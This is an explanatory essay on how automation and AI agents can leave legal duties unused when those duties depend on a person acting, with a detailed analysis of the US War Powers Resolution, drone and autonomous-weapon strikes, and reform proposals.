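# Oversight Laws That Depend on Human Involvement, and How Automation Leaves Them Unused

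## How a law can depend on a person being involved

Many legal duties apply only if a condition is met. For example, a driver who hits a parked car must leave a name and address. A trigger is the condition that must be met before a legal duty, limit or review applies, in this case hitting the parked car. If the condition isn't met, nobody has broken the rule, and a court or an inspector has nothing to enforce.

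Some triggers require a person to face danger, make a decision, sign a document, hold a job or practise under a licence. These human-dependent triggers cause no trouble as long as people do the work. Automation, which means having software or a machine do what a person did, can leave the condition unmet even though the effect on the public stays the same. Lawyers disagree about how often this happens, because courts can interpret old wording to cover new machines.

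In simplified form (none of these rules is a quotation from a statute) the five kinds look like this:

| What the person does | A rule of this kind | What the person stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Faces danger | If soldiers enter combat, the president must report to the legislature | The political cost of fighting |
| Decides | If an official refuses a permit, the official must give reasons | Thought about the individual case |
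| Signs | If a director signs the accounts, the director answers for false figures | Somebody to hold to account |
| Holds a job | If a firm employs 50 people, it must warn them before closing | The size of the business |
| Holds a licence | If a licensed engineer finds a dangerous fault, the engineer must report it | Training, and a licence to lose |

A rule that allows an act only if a person does it is easy to confuse with a rule that imposes a duty when a person does it. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives two examples of the first kind. Software can draft a company's figures, but under the Indian accountancy institute's rules only a human chartered accountant can certify the financial statements. Indian road law requires a driver in effective control, which legal commentators take to rule out fully driverless cars. Automating the act would break either of these rules,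 whereas under the second kind of rule the automated act can go ahead and the duty no longer applies.

### Why lawmakers relied on people as a sign

When a law's trigger involves a person, that person often stood in for something harder to define. Voters care about soldiers' deaths, so sending soldiers is politically risky for a government, and a legislature that wants a say over war can make their deployment the trigger. Requiring an official to decide a case means that someone has to open the file, and requiring a signature ties a name to the document. A law may count employees because an inspector can check a payroll in a morning, whereas lawyers would argue for years over an employer's "economic weight".

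In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) uses the stock example of a "no vehicles in the park" rule to explain why lawmakers don't always legislate for their aim directly. If the aim is quiet, they could ban noise that disturbs other people, which would match the aim closely. But a noise rule is harder to apply, both for the people who must obey it and for whoever judges breaches, and it may conflict with another aim, such as allowing a campaign rally. So lawmakers settle for a rule that only probably serves its purpose. Such a rule is under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose would cover. New technology makes this problem worse. Bennett Moses gives the example of a noisy, dirty hover car that flies above the park and never drives through it.

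A law can use a person's involvement as a sign of the effect that worries the lawmaker. While only people could do the work, that effect never occurred without a person's involvement, so a rule triggered by that involvement covered every case. Drafters had no reason to write "officer or machine". Once software can produce the effect alone, the rule misses cases even though nobody has amended it.

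### A town rule before and after software

Suppose a town has this rule: "An officer who orders a home cleared must file a report." Each report gives the officer's name and the grounds for the order, and goes to the town council and the tenant. In an ordinary year, officers order 40 homes cleared and file 40 reports. A report takes an afternoon to write, so officers hesitate in doubtful cases.

The housing department then buys a program that scores each building using inspectors' photographs, fire-alarm records and notices of overdue repairs, and sends the tenants an order when the score passes a limit. The following year the program issues 36 orders and the officers issue four. The town still clears 40 homes, but it files only four reports. The department has complied with the rule, although no one has recorded why the other 36 households had to leave.

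There is also little reason to expect the number to stay at 40, because the officers' working hours no longer limit it. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such limits latent structural constraints, meaning practical burdens that arise from the state of technology and restrain conduct without legislation. For instance, people long kept their anonymity because finding and combining scattered records took too much work. A new technology can suddenly remove such a burden, and policymakers may not have noticed that they depended on it. Surden was writing about privacy, but officers' hours fit the description well, so the town has lost a practical limit as well as a legal one.

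### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The town's scoring program is an old kind of automation. Somebody fixed its inputs and limit beforehand, and it replaces the officer's arithmetic. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction, can take over much more. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) explains in *Governing with agentic AI* that a person sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system plans the steps and uses other tools. In the town, an agent could read the file, write to the landlord for a missing certificate, weigh the tenant's reply and send the order.

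METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also cautions that test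 tasks are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score.

Models do less well where the work calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a human-dependent trigger lapses when software does the work, well or badly, and a town can let software weigh a tenant's reply long before it should. Public bodies are already using agents. Konkel (2026), in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported nearly 200 of them running autonomously at that agency, which supports the US armed forces.

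### The argument that many of these gaps do not exist

The town's lawyer has two questions to answer. The first is whether an order from the program counts as an order from an officer. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) calls this an application uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an existing rule covers the facts. If the rule does not cover them, the second question is whether it can still achieve its aim, which the paper calls a normative uncertainty.

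Many lawyers would answer yes to the first question and never reach the second. They would argue that courts read a statute in the light of its purpose, and that the council plainly wanted somebody to account for each clearance. On their view, the program is a tool and its acts count as its user's, so the officer who started it has "ordered" the clearance of every home on its list and owes 36 reports. More generally, they would say, the law attributes a system's acts to its deployer, the person, company or public body that puts it to use. Bennett Moses, in the earlier article *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives the example of murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. On this account, most technological developments require no change in the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the belief that fast technological change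 demands fast lawmaking "widely held, and often wrong". Maarten Herbosch, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements to the law of civil wrongs, not an overhaul. Some statutes settle the matter expressly, through deeming provisions that treat a computer's output as a named official's decision.

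The argument has some historical support. Courts once admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if it met strict conditions. These included that the record was the original or first permanent copy, and that it was based on first-hand observation by someone who knew the facts. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals. When printouts failed the test, many courts changed the rule and admitted them, as Bennett Moses recounts.

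The same article gives an example in which interpretation was less successful. In 1995 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission interpreted the Americans with Disabilities Act as protecting healthy people whom an employer rejected because of a genetic test. The Supreme Court later read the Act's present-tense verb "limits" to exclude disabilities that a person might develop in future, which seemed to rule out the Commission's interpretation. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008. Bennett Moses concludes that creative interpretation can solve some problems of this sort, but not all.

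The comparison with murder is also weaker than it looks. The law of murder forbids a result, so a person who kills with a new kind of weapon has still broken it. The town's rule applies only if a person performs a particular act, so somebody must show that switching on a program in January counts as ordering a particular home cleared in June. Legislators seem to have seen this difficulty even with murder. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced models, refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if … committed by a human", as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*. The drafters would not have needed those words if they had thought every such act was already attributable to a human.

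Suppose the town's lawyer still wins the point, and the officer must file the 36 missing reports. The officer can report only the score. Attribution achieves one purpose of the rule, making a named person accountable, but not another, making someone think about the case. It does not satisfy some other triggers at all. A court may attribute a drone's flight to the president who ordered it, but no soldier is in danger. A firm may be responsible for everything its software does, but the software does not count as an employee. The counter-view is therefore strongest for triggers that depend on deciding or signing, and much weaker where the law depends on danger or headcount.

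Such a law also needs an identifiable deployer who cannot disclaim responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) accepts that statutes already let automated conduct bind a person, but treats which person as an open question. A deployer may disclaim conduct it neither directed nor foresaw, or may be a company that has since dissolved. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss propose that the law fix responsibility at the moment of delegation, so that whoever lets an agent act without prior review takes on the legal duties that go with that choice. Until the question is settled, the uncertainty falls on someone. Crootof and Ard point out that a permissive stance towards a new technology leaves the people it harms with the burden of getting rules changed. In the town, those people are tenants who have just lost their homes.

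### Avoidance, side effect and rightful lapse

When a trigger does lapse, the reason matters. The head of the housing department, tired of hearing the reports read aloud at council meetings, may buy the program so that no officer ever "orders" anything. This is deliberate avoidance, and Bennett Moses describes its equivalent in tax law, where a lawyer rearranges a client's conduct so that a provision will not apply to it. Lawmakers can add a clause against evasion, but someone then has to prove why the department head bought the program.

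The town might instead lose half its officers to a budget cut and use the program to fill the gap. The reports would still stop, though nobody had thought about them. This is probably the more common case. Bennett Moses observes that inventors did not build railways or computers to escape the law. Most deployers of AI agents have ordinary reasons too. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop after staffing and resource cuts. Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and close network monitoring, and he did not suggest that he wanted to escape a legal duty. A clause against evasion would not cover a case like this.

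Sometimes, though, the duty ought to lapse. Suppose the town also requires any officer who enters a condemned building to take a second officer along. If a robot goes in instead, there is nobody to protect, and sending two officers in after it would create the danger the rule was meant to reduce. Rules with more than one purpose are harder. If the second officer was also there to see how the first one treated the tenants, the robot removes the danger but leaves the tenants without a witness. Whether the duty should survive depends on which purpose counted, and the text of a rule often doesn't specify that. The US War Powers Resolution puts a 60-day limit on "hostilities" without defining the word, and lawyers have argued over whether Congress cared about the danger to American soldiers for its own sake or took it as a sign that the country was at war.

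## War powers and the risk to soldiers

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto, in the final stages of the Vietnam War. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* recounts how that war had grown by small steps, as presidents sent advisers, then let them take a limited part in the fighting, then ordered air operations considered "limited risk". Between 1964 and 1967, the US force rose from about 25,000 to almost 500,000. By then, a vote to cut off funding would have looked like a betrayal of the troops in the field, so Congress wanted a say in future wars before they reached that point.

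### The report and the 60-day limit

Unless Congress has declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending US forces into certain situations abroad. The most important, Ma explains in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*, is "hostilities" or circumstances in which hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must also report when forces equipped for combat enter another country's territory, airspace or waters, and when a combat-equipped force already there grows substantially. Presidents filed 105 of these reports from 1975 through 2019.

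Only actual or imminent hostilities start the 60-day limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the days run from the report or from the date it was due, whichever comes first, so a president cannot delay the limit by failing to report. After 60 days, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the operation or extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw. If Congress does not vote, the operation has to end.

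The executive branch's own lawyers have mostly accepted the 60-day limit, though critics have long asked how a president could have constitutional authority to fight on day 59 and lose it by day 61. In 1980 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Congress could generally impose the limit, and the Obama administration endorsed that opinion in 2011, as Chesney (2011) reported in *Koh on the Constitutionality of WPR 60-Day Clock*. A president who accepts the limit but wants to keep fighting needs another argument, usually that the operation does not amount to hostilities.

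Congress can also order forces out before the 60 days end. The 1973 text lets it do so by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in *INS v. Chadha*, and most lawyers now doubt that such a resolution binds the president. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto, so opponents of a war may need two-thirds of each chamber. Both procedures apply only to forces "engaged in hostilities", so a narrow definition of "hostilities" weakens Congress's power to order forces out as well as the automatic 60-day limit.

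### Two readings from the 1970s

These provisions do not make the limit conditional on danger to soldiers. Whether triggering it requires human involvement depends on what "hostilities" means, and the two branches gave different answers within two years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in its 1973 report that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was "somewhat broader in scope". Hostilities included both fighting that had begun and "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" but which carried a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975 Congress asked the executive branch how it understood the word. Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, the Defense Department's general counsel, replied that it meant US units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile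 forces". They added that hostilities were imminent when hostile fire posed a serious risk to the safety of US forces.

Suppose a US ship fires missiles at a camp 500 miles away and kills 30 people, who have no weapon that can reach the ship. On the committee's reading, this clearly counts as hostilities because fighting has begun. It may not count on the 1975 reading, since the two sides have not exchanged fire and no American is at risk. The 1975 wording makes the statute's application depend on whether an American is in danger, a condition that does not appear in the statute's text.

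Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues that the committee's view should prevail because Congress enacted the law over a veto, and it would be strange to prefer the later opinion of the executive branch, which had tried to stop it. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, took the other side in his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He said the House report did not make clear what either "hostilities" or "armed conflict" meant. Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, had admitted that "hostilities" was vague and had told a House hearing that the decision "would be for the President to make". Leigh and Hoffmann themselves had written that the word could be defined meaningfully only in relation to actual facts.

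Koh's evidence shows that Congress left room for judgment, but not that it wanted the judgment to depend on American casualties. The clause on the 30 extra days is better evidence on that question, because it includes a condition about the safety of US forces. The drafters could have put such a condition in the 60-day limit but didn't. A defender of the 1975 letter can answer that the same clause shows the drafters had in mind operations with troops who would be hard to withdraw safely. Both inferences are fair, but the first is closer to the text.

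### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign against Muammar Qadhafi's forces in Libya, and President Obama reported it to Congress within 48 hours. On 4 April US forces handed the lead to NATO. By 20 May, the 60th day after the report, Congress had not authorised the campaign, but US aircraft were still flying in it.

Koh told the senators that the administration was not claiming a right to violate the Resolution. He argued that four facts together meant the operation was not the kind of hostilities that the 60-day limit addressed. The mission was limited, with US forces supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians under a UN Security Council resolution. Their exposure was also limited, since they had suffered no casualties, faced no threat of significant casualties and had no sustained confrontation with the enemy. Just Security summarises the other two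 facts as a low risk of escalation, because there were no US ground troops, and modest military means, consisting of strikes on air defences as needed and occasional Predator drone attacks on particular targets.

Past practice partly supported Koh's position. Earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule in Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 or in Somalia in 1993, where, in Koh's words, "significant fighting plainly did occur". If those operations fell outside the rule, Libya seemed easier to exempt. But the examples could equally show that presidents had been ignoring the rule for decades.

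The journalist Charlie Savage reported that Obama had overridden the Office of Legal Counsel and lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments, who disagreed with Koh. According to emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, the committee invited these lawyers to testify, but they declined.

The committee then approved legislation declaring that the Libya operations did "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution". The text included "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", as well as US help with intelligence, logistics and search and rescue. The committee thus rejected the idea that an operation falls outside the law if it poses little risk to soldiers. But Congress was divided. The committee's chairman, John Kerry, had argued in June that US forces were not in hostilities because "No American is being shot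 at", a remark Koh quoted. House Speaker John Boehner said on 1 June that the administration had met the law's requirements, but soon afterwards warned Obama that the administration would be in violation unless it obtained authorisation or withdrew.

Senator Richard Lugar also asked Koh whether US forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya, and reminded him that the House report had treated "hostilities" as the broader term. In *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh accepted that US forces were in an armed conflict for purposes of international law. The administration was therefore denying that there were hostilities while accepting that there was an armed conflict, the narrower term. The two terms belong to different bodies of law, and a lawyer can define them separately, but only by disregarding the House report.

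Koh had called the argument "carefully limited to the facts of the present operation", but by Ma's account those four factors became the executive branch's standard for what counts as hostilities.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The White House reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, which put the 60-day limit at 3 November. By Just Security's count, the military had carried out 15 such strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific by 2 November, killing 65 people. Congress had not authorised the strikes, though a joint resolution to stop those in the Caribbean had failed in the Senate.

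The strikes continued after T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a handful of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official explained the reasoning to reporters anonymously. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) quotes the official as saying that "even at its broadest" the War Powers Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official said that the operations did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because most of the strikes were carried out by unmanned aircraft launched from ships in international waters, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

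A few anonymous sentences are a thin basis for judging this legal theory, but it has more support than its critics usually allow. It fits the 1975 letter almost exactly, since nobody exchanged fire and US forces faced no serious risk, whereas American pilots over Libya were at least flying over a country with air defences. The law's purpose also gives it some support. Congress found Vietnam hard to stop because cutting off money would have meant abandoning soldiers in the field. If an operation has no soldiers in the field, Congress can end it later without that difficulty and has less need of an automatic limit.

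One objection is that Vietnam also started with "limited risk". According to The Cipher Brief, Congress meant the law to cover operations that look low-risk at first, since they may draw the country into a war that nobody voted for. Events gave this some support, as by May 2026 the United States had also bombed Venezuela, again without authorisation. That does not prove that the boat strikes led to the bombing, but the strikes' low risk did not keep the wider confrontation small.

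The boat argument also goes further than Koh's. Koh's argument depended on four facts together, while the official's statement relies mainly on one of them, the safety of US personnel. The boat strikes were not part of a NATO operation and had no UN mandate. The administration had also told Congress that it was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, so, like the Obama administration, it was in the awkward position of claiming an armed conflict without hostilities. The phrase "even at its broadest" is also historically wrong, because the House committee read "hostilities" to include confrontations in which nobody had fired.

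### What earlier reports to Congress prove

The administration's own report of 4 September is harder to explain. The boats were in international waters, so the strikes did not involve a combat force entering another country or growing there. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* concludes that the White House must have reported the first strike because it regarded the strike as hostilities. The later strikes were of the same kind, against similar targets in the same region.

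Presidents had reported other attacks made from a distance, with little risk to Americans. President Clinton reported the Tomahawk missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. Obama reported strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump reported strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018.

These reports are good evidence of practice, but weaker than an admission of hostilities. Presidents usually avoid specifying which ground for reporting applies, so that they can later deny that there were hostilities. Each of those earlier strikes also ended within a day or so, so reporting them did not constrain the president, because the 60-day limit could never take effect. The boat campaign, however, lasted long enough for the classification to matter, and the administration changed its position just as the deadline arrived.

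Majorities in Congress have also rejected a test based on danger to Americans. The Quaker lobby group FCNL points to two resolutions that passed both chambers. The 2019 resolution treated the mid-air refuelling of other countries' aircraft in the Yemen war as hostilities, and the 2020 resolution did the same for the drone killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so they show what most members thought but are not law.

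One later statute avoids the problem of definition, at least for reporting. Since December 2023 the president has had to report to several congressional committees within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces "are involved in an attack or hostilities", whether they are attacking or defending. The U.S. Code requires the report to give the legal authority for the operation and the numbers of combatants and civilians killed or injured. A drone strike on a boat is an attack even if it is not hostilities, so the president must report it however far away US forces are. A defender of the administration could even argue that only this law required the White House to report the September strike to Congress, though it chose to report under the War Powers Resolution. But the 2023 law has no time limit, and it doesn't prevent the president from ordering another attack after reporting the first.

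The boat strikes had killed more than 200 people by 24 August 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug-smuggling boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 2 people*.

### Distance and autonomy

None of this depended on artificial intelligence. The aircraft were "unmanned" only in that people flew them by remote control. The official's argument rests on how far those people were from the target, so it would apply equally well to a long-range missile or a bomber crew flying out of reach. It also applies whether a person or a program chose the boat.

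Autonomous weapons would nevertheless strengthen and extend the argument. Remote control of this kind still involved ships and crews in the region, and the official had to add that the boats could not hit them. That claim would be much harder to make about a state with missiles than about smugglers. If a weapon could travel from US territory, find its target and attack without a crew nearby, the president could give the same answer about a far more dangerous enemy, without even having to argue that a machine does not count as "armed forces". On the 1975 reading, even heavy fighting could fall outside the limit if the enemy could destroy only machines. On the 1973 reading, automation would change nothing, because the danger of armed conflict between two countries does not depend on whether the aircraft have crews on board.

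### Iran in 2026

In the war with Iran, the 60-day limit passed while Americans were in obvious danger. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. A report was due within 48 hours, and the 60 days ran from that deadline to 1 May. By early May, 13 US service members had died and hundreds had been injured.

Trump could not argue that US soldiers were safe in the Iran war, and he did not try to. Instead, he told Congress in a letter on 1 May that the hostilities that had begun on 28 February had "terminated", as PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported. He cited a ceasefire of 7 April and said that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since. Just Security notes that presidents rarely concede so openly that hostilities took place.

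This argument would have been reasonable if the fighting had stopped, but it had not. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, and marines landed from helicopters to seize it. Three days after the letter, US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 5 May that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. These exchanges of fire were hostilities even by the executive branch's own 1975 definition, so the administration's claim was wrong. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that in June government inspectors began a review required by law and acknowledged that the conflict had passed 60 days, while officials still insisted that hostilities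 were over.

In July, Trump notified Congress that hostilities with Iran had resumed on 7 July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) described the notice as opening a new 60-day window. Senators of both parties questioned whether this was a way round the law, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). Earlier presidents had used the same method. President Reagan treated clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of separate incidents, each with its own report. President Obama did much the same in the first months of the campaign against Islamic State in 2014, as did President Biden with strikes on Iran-backed militias in 2023 and 2024. Even on the new count, the window closed in the first half of September, unless the president claimed the extra 30 days.

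Congress voted once to end the war. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called it the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. That overlooks the resolutions on Yemen and Iran that Trump vetoed in 2019 and 2020, although those were joint resolutions, which go to the president, and this one did not. A White House official dismissed the resolution because it never went to the president, and added that there were no longer any hostilities to remove forces from.

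Later attempts failed. In July the Senate rejected a measure soon after the House had adopted a separate one (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*). On 24 September another failed in the Senate, 49–50. It was the Senate's 14th vote on the war, and only the June resolution had passed (ABC News, *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism*, 2026). By then 18 US service members had died and more than 800 had been wounded. A resolution on Venezuela had also narrowly failed when Vice President JD Vance broke a tie (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

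The votes complicate the idea that soldiers' deaths make a war politically damaging. In a June poll, only one American in four thought the Iran war had been worth its costs. Yet Jon Husted, a Republican senator in a close race for re-election, voted against the September resolution even though he wanted the war over quickly to bring down petrol prices. The danger to troops meant that the fighting counted as hostilities under any definition, but Congress still lacked the votes to stop it.

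The courts have not filled the gap. Members of Congress sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and lost, and Ma describes judges as generally reluctant to settle war powers disputes between the other two branches. Hurowitz (2026) reported in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War* that NIAC Action, an Iranian-American group, sued in September 2026 to have the Iran war declared unconstitutional. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution had warned in June that it was unclear who would have standing, the right to bring such a case. Even if NIAC Action wins, the ruling might not settle whether hostilities require danger to Americans, because Trump conceded in May that the fighting with Iran had been hostilities.

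## War powers when no soldiers are sent

The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report only when "United States Armed Forces are introduced" into hostilities, or into another country while equipped for combat. The requirement that forces be "introduced" gets less attention than the word "hostilities", but it is a separate condition. A president could therefore admit that the United States is fighting and still argue that it has not introduced any armed forces.

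In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2014) predicted that the use of drones, cyber tools and pre-programmed weapons would fall outside the Resolution because it would meet neither condition. He reads "armed forces" as meaning people, so using a weapon that works far from any soldier does not introduce armed forces. Its use also would not count as hostilities under the four factors from the Libya dispute, because it exposes few Americans to harm and may be hard to trace.

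Jensen imagines an ally that asks for help against insurgents. The president sends 100 armed drones, which take off from a neighbouring country and are flown by pilots in Nevada. In another version, autonomous sentry systems guard the ally's government buildings. Jensen concludes that neither operation would trigger the Resolution, however destructive it was.

### Whether "armed forces" means people

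The Resolution defines "introduction" only in part. Under the U.S. Code, the term "includes the assignment of members of such armed forces" to command, coordinate, accompany or help move foreign troops who are fighting or about to fight. Jensen takes "members" as a sign that the drafters had people in mind. He also cites the 1973 debates, in which one congressman talked about Americans' "sons" and several others about "troops".

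This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Includes" normally adds to a word's ordinary meaning, so the clause adds military advisers without excluding machines. And if "armed forces" already meant people, the drafters had no need to write "members of such armed forces". Jensen raises this objection in a footnote but thinks the evidence is, on balance, against it. Legislators who mentioned troops in the debates were not choosing people over machines, because a president in 1973 could hardly fight a war without troops.

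Presidents' past conduct also counts against Jensen's argument. President Clinton reported the 1998 missile strikes, and the White House reported the first boat strike in 2025, although neither attack put an American on the ground. Jensen cites Libya as an operation that the president thought he need not report, but President Obama did report it and disputed only the time limit. Presidents have had little need to argue about the meaning of "introduced" while they could get what they wanted by reading "hostilities" narrowly.

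The argument remains available, though. In a 2011 report to Congress, which Jensen quotes, the Defense Department wrote that cyber operations might not involve "the introduction of armed forces personnel". The department added the word "personnel", which does not appear in that part of the statute.

### Jensen's amendment and three cases

Jensen would extend the Resolution to any case in which "Armed Forces personnel, supplies or capabilities are introduced or effectuated". He would define a capability as any service, process, function or action that the armed forces use to produce a military effect. He would also add situations "that violate the sovereignty of a foreign nation" alongside hostilities.

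Suppose a pilot in Nevada flies a drone into another country without its consent and kills ten people. On the wider reading of the current text, the Air Force has entered foreign airspace equipped for combat and the president must report to Congress, whereas on Jensen's reading nobody has entered. His amendment would require a report, since the drone is a capability and the flight violates sovereignty. The 2023 law on reporting attacks, which has no time limit, already avoids the problem because the U.S. Code requires only that the armed forces be "involved" in an attack.

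With an autonomous vessel, it can be unclear when the duty to report arises. Suppose the Navy launches one in spring, during peacetime, to patrol international waters, with instructions to attack certain ships under certain conditions. In October a crisis breaks out, and the vessel enters another country's waters and sinks a patrol boat. Nobody sends anything in October, so a president could argue that the only introduction took place in spring, when there was nothing to report. Jensen chose the word "effectuated" for weapons that lie dormant, and under his amendment the duty would arise when the vessel acted. But the president would then have 48 hours to report an event that the White House might not know about if the enemy had jammed the vessel's radio.

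For cyber operations, Jensen's precedent is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. News reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Bombing the centrifuges would have immediately raised the question of whether the Resolution applied, but neither President Bush nor President Obama reported the malware to Congress as hostilities. An AI agent could go further than Stuxnet by finding its own way through foreign networks and choosing which machines to attack. Jensen's amendment would cover such an agent as a capability, but only if the operation violated sovereignty, and governments disagree about when hacking does. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace. The amendment would not apply if the CIA ran the agent, because Jensen left intelligence agencies to other statutes.

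The amendment also has a gap that Jensen doesn't discuss. "Violate" excludes operations that the other country consents to, and in his example the ally invited the drones. The drones would not be in hostilities under the executive's four factors either. Sending the 100 drones would therefore not start the 60-day limit, though it would require a report because armed capabilities would be entering foreign airspace.

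In other cases the amendment might do too much. Jensen wanted Congress to get notice and regarded the 60-day time limit as probably unconstitutional, but he added sovereignty to the paragraph that triggers that limit. A military hacking operation that ran for a year without hurting anyone could then need a vote of Congress to continue.

### How the reform proposals word it

Some proposals that seem neutral about technology still depend on soldiers. The law professor Geoffrey Corn suggested requiring notice to Congress whenever the president issues mission-specific rules of engagement, which permit force beyond self-defence. A president would be unlikely to withhold such rules from troops just to avoid Congress, since that would put their lives at risk. Jensen points out that nobody needs to protect a drone in this way, so a president using drones would not face the same pressure to issue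 the rules. Ma would define hostilities to include US troops using lethal force as well as facing it. This would cover the pilot in Nevada, but perhaps not a weapon that selects its own target.

The U.S. Senate's *National Security Powers Act of 2021*, a bill introduced by Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders, would define hostilities to include all "lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces", even if the force was intermittent or "deployed remotely". This would defeat the argument that the boat strikes were not hostilities. But the bill defines "United States forces" as "individuals", specifically deployed military or paramilitary personnel, or those who use potentially lethal force in cyberspace. A lawyer could argue that a pilot at a base in Nevada is not "deployed", although another clause expressly covers remotely piloted attacks. The bill does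 not settle whether autonomous force counts, so if a vessel chose its own target months after launch, the lawyer could ask which individual had used force.

The *War Powers Amendments of 2021*, a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Peter DeFazio, goes further. In words close to Jensen's, it defines United States Forces to include "capabilities established, directed, or otherwise used" by the armed forces. Its definition of hostilities lists cyber attacks and violations of sovereignty. The bill would also make three of the Libya factors irrelevant, namely the scope of the mission, the risk of casualties, and the risk of escalation.

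The table shows whether each text would subject the three cases to a time limit or to a vote of Congress.

| Case | Present law | Jensen's amendment | U.S. Senate bill, 2021 | U.S. House of Representatives bill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone piloted from Nevada, without the other country's consent | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Autonomous vessel that attacks months after launch | Disputed, with a further doubt about timing | Yes, once it acts | Doubtful, because only individuals count as forces | Yes |
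| AI agent that wrecks a factory's machines | Probably not | Yes, if the hacking violates sovereignty | Only if it could kill | Yes |

The House text's coverage has a drawback, because its list of hostilities also includes "intelligence sharing". A president might therefore need Congress's authorisation before telling an ally where an enemy unit is. Many members who want a vote on bombing would not want one on sharing intelligence. Neither bill became law.

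Three proposals from 2026 address other problems and would not help with the autonomous vessel. Senator Adam Schiff's draft resolution, *To direct the removal of United States Armed Forces from hostilities*, concerns only Iran and uses "hostilities" without defining it. Representative John Larson's bill, *To amend the War Powers Resolution*, would cut off money for operations that breach the Resolution. Representative Steven Horsford's amendment, *Modification to congressional notification framework under War Powers Resolution*, would change which congressional leaders receive the 48-hour report. This focus is understandable, since the war at issue that year had obvious casualties.

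### Five seconds for a human decision

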